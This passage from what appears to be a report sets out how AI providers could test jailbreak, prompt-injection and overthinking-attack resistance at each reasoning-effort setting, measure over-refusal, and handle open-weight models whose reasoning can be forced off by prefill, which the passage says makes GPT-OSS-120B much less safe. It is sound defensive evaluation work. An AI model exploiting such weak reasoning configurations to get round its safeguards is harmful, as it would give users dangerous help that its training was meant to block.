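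Testing 400 requests five times each in all 30 combinations would take 60,000 runs. Measuring over-refusal on 400 harmless requests, five times each in ten configurations, would take 20,000 more. If the average run produced 5,000 output tokens, the whole test would cost $20,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, not counting input tokens and judging. Tests of agents would cost more, because one run can involve dozens of model calls.

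A provider could save most of this by testing in two stages:

1. **Screen every setting.** Try the same 100 requests once in each of the 30 combinations, and 100 harmless requests once in each of the ten configurations. This takes 4,000 runs.
2. **Retest the weakest settings.** For each type of attack, test the default setting and the two that did worst, using 400 new requests five times each. This takes 18,000 runs. Then try 400 harmless requests once in each setting chosen for this stage. There are at most seven of these, so this adds up to 2,800 runs.

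The total is at most 24,800 runs, less than a third of the full test. The second stage needs new requests because the weakest setting in the first stage may have ranked weakest only by chance. If all ten settings had a true attack success rate of 20 per cent, the highest measured rate among them would average about 26 per cent with 100 requests per setting.

The first stage can miss rare failures. If 1 per cent of attacks succeed in a setting, a test of 100 requests would show no successes about 37 per cent of the time. For the most dangerous requests, such as those about weapons that could cause mass casualties, the full test is probably worth the money.

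For jailbreaks, the provider should report the success rate in the weakest setting and the share of requests that succeed in at least one setting. The provider can also use the repeated attempts to test whether switching settings helps the attacker, by comparing five attempts in the weakest setting with five spread across all three. For injections, the provider should give more weight to the default setting, since most victims will be using it. For overthinking attacks, the provider should report the added cost in each setting.

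Attackers also need to practise against each setting before the test. In the GPT-5.6 Terra experiment, the attacker practised only at medium effort. Testers should record reasoning tokens on every run to confirm that each setting took effect, which would probably have exposed Gray Swan's labelling error.

The provider has to repeat the test for each new model. Anthropic says that the same effort level produces different amounts of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, so a developer can infer little about "high" on one from a test of "high" on the other.

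If the weakest setting fails the test, the provider can remove that setting, strengthen the safeguards or train the modes together. The provider then has to test again, including on harmless requests, because any of these changes could increase over-refusal.

### Who publishes results by setting

Anthropic comes closest to publishing a test of how well one model resists attack at each reasoning setting. Its system cards give prompt injection results with thinking on and off, but don't break them down by effort level. OpenAI's separate jailbreak results for GPT-5 covered two different models, not two settings of the same model.

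It is unclear whether any official safety framework requires results at every setting. A framework that required only one score per model would let the developer choose a favourable setting or average a weak setting with a strong one.

Anthropic tells customers to run an "effort sweep", trying their own tasks at different effort levels and comparing the results. The advice concerns quality, speed and cost. A customer already running a sweep could add a set of attacks and some harmless requests that look suspicious with relatively little extra work.

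### Open-weight models

None of these restrictions binds people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because they write the text that switches thinking on or off and can change the software that enforces any limit. For example, a member of Google's developer forum explains in *Disable thinking for Gemma 4* that a marker at the start of the system prompt usually turns on Gemma 4's thinking, and that removing the marker turns it off.

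Companies that host open-weight models can restrict which reasoning settings their customers use. According to Tinfoil's *Reasoning effort*, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always use reasoning on its service, while the gpt-oss models accept only low, medium and high and return an error for "none". Tinfoil accepts an effort level for Llama 3.3 70B without an error even though that model doesn't reason, so a developer who switched to it could wrongly believe that reasoning was still on.

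An attacker can avoid a host's limits by using a different host or downloading the weights. GPT-OSS-120B's standard format has no setting to turn reasoning off, but in the prefill tests researchers made the model answer directly, and it became much less safe. The format hid this weak configuration from ordinary users but did not remove it from the model.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to test it with thinking forced off, even if the official software doesn't offer that option, and with planted openings in each mode. Any protection also has to come from the model's training. Training both modes together can help, but someone with the weights can undo it by retraining the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make them switch.
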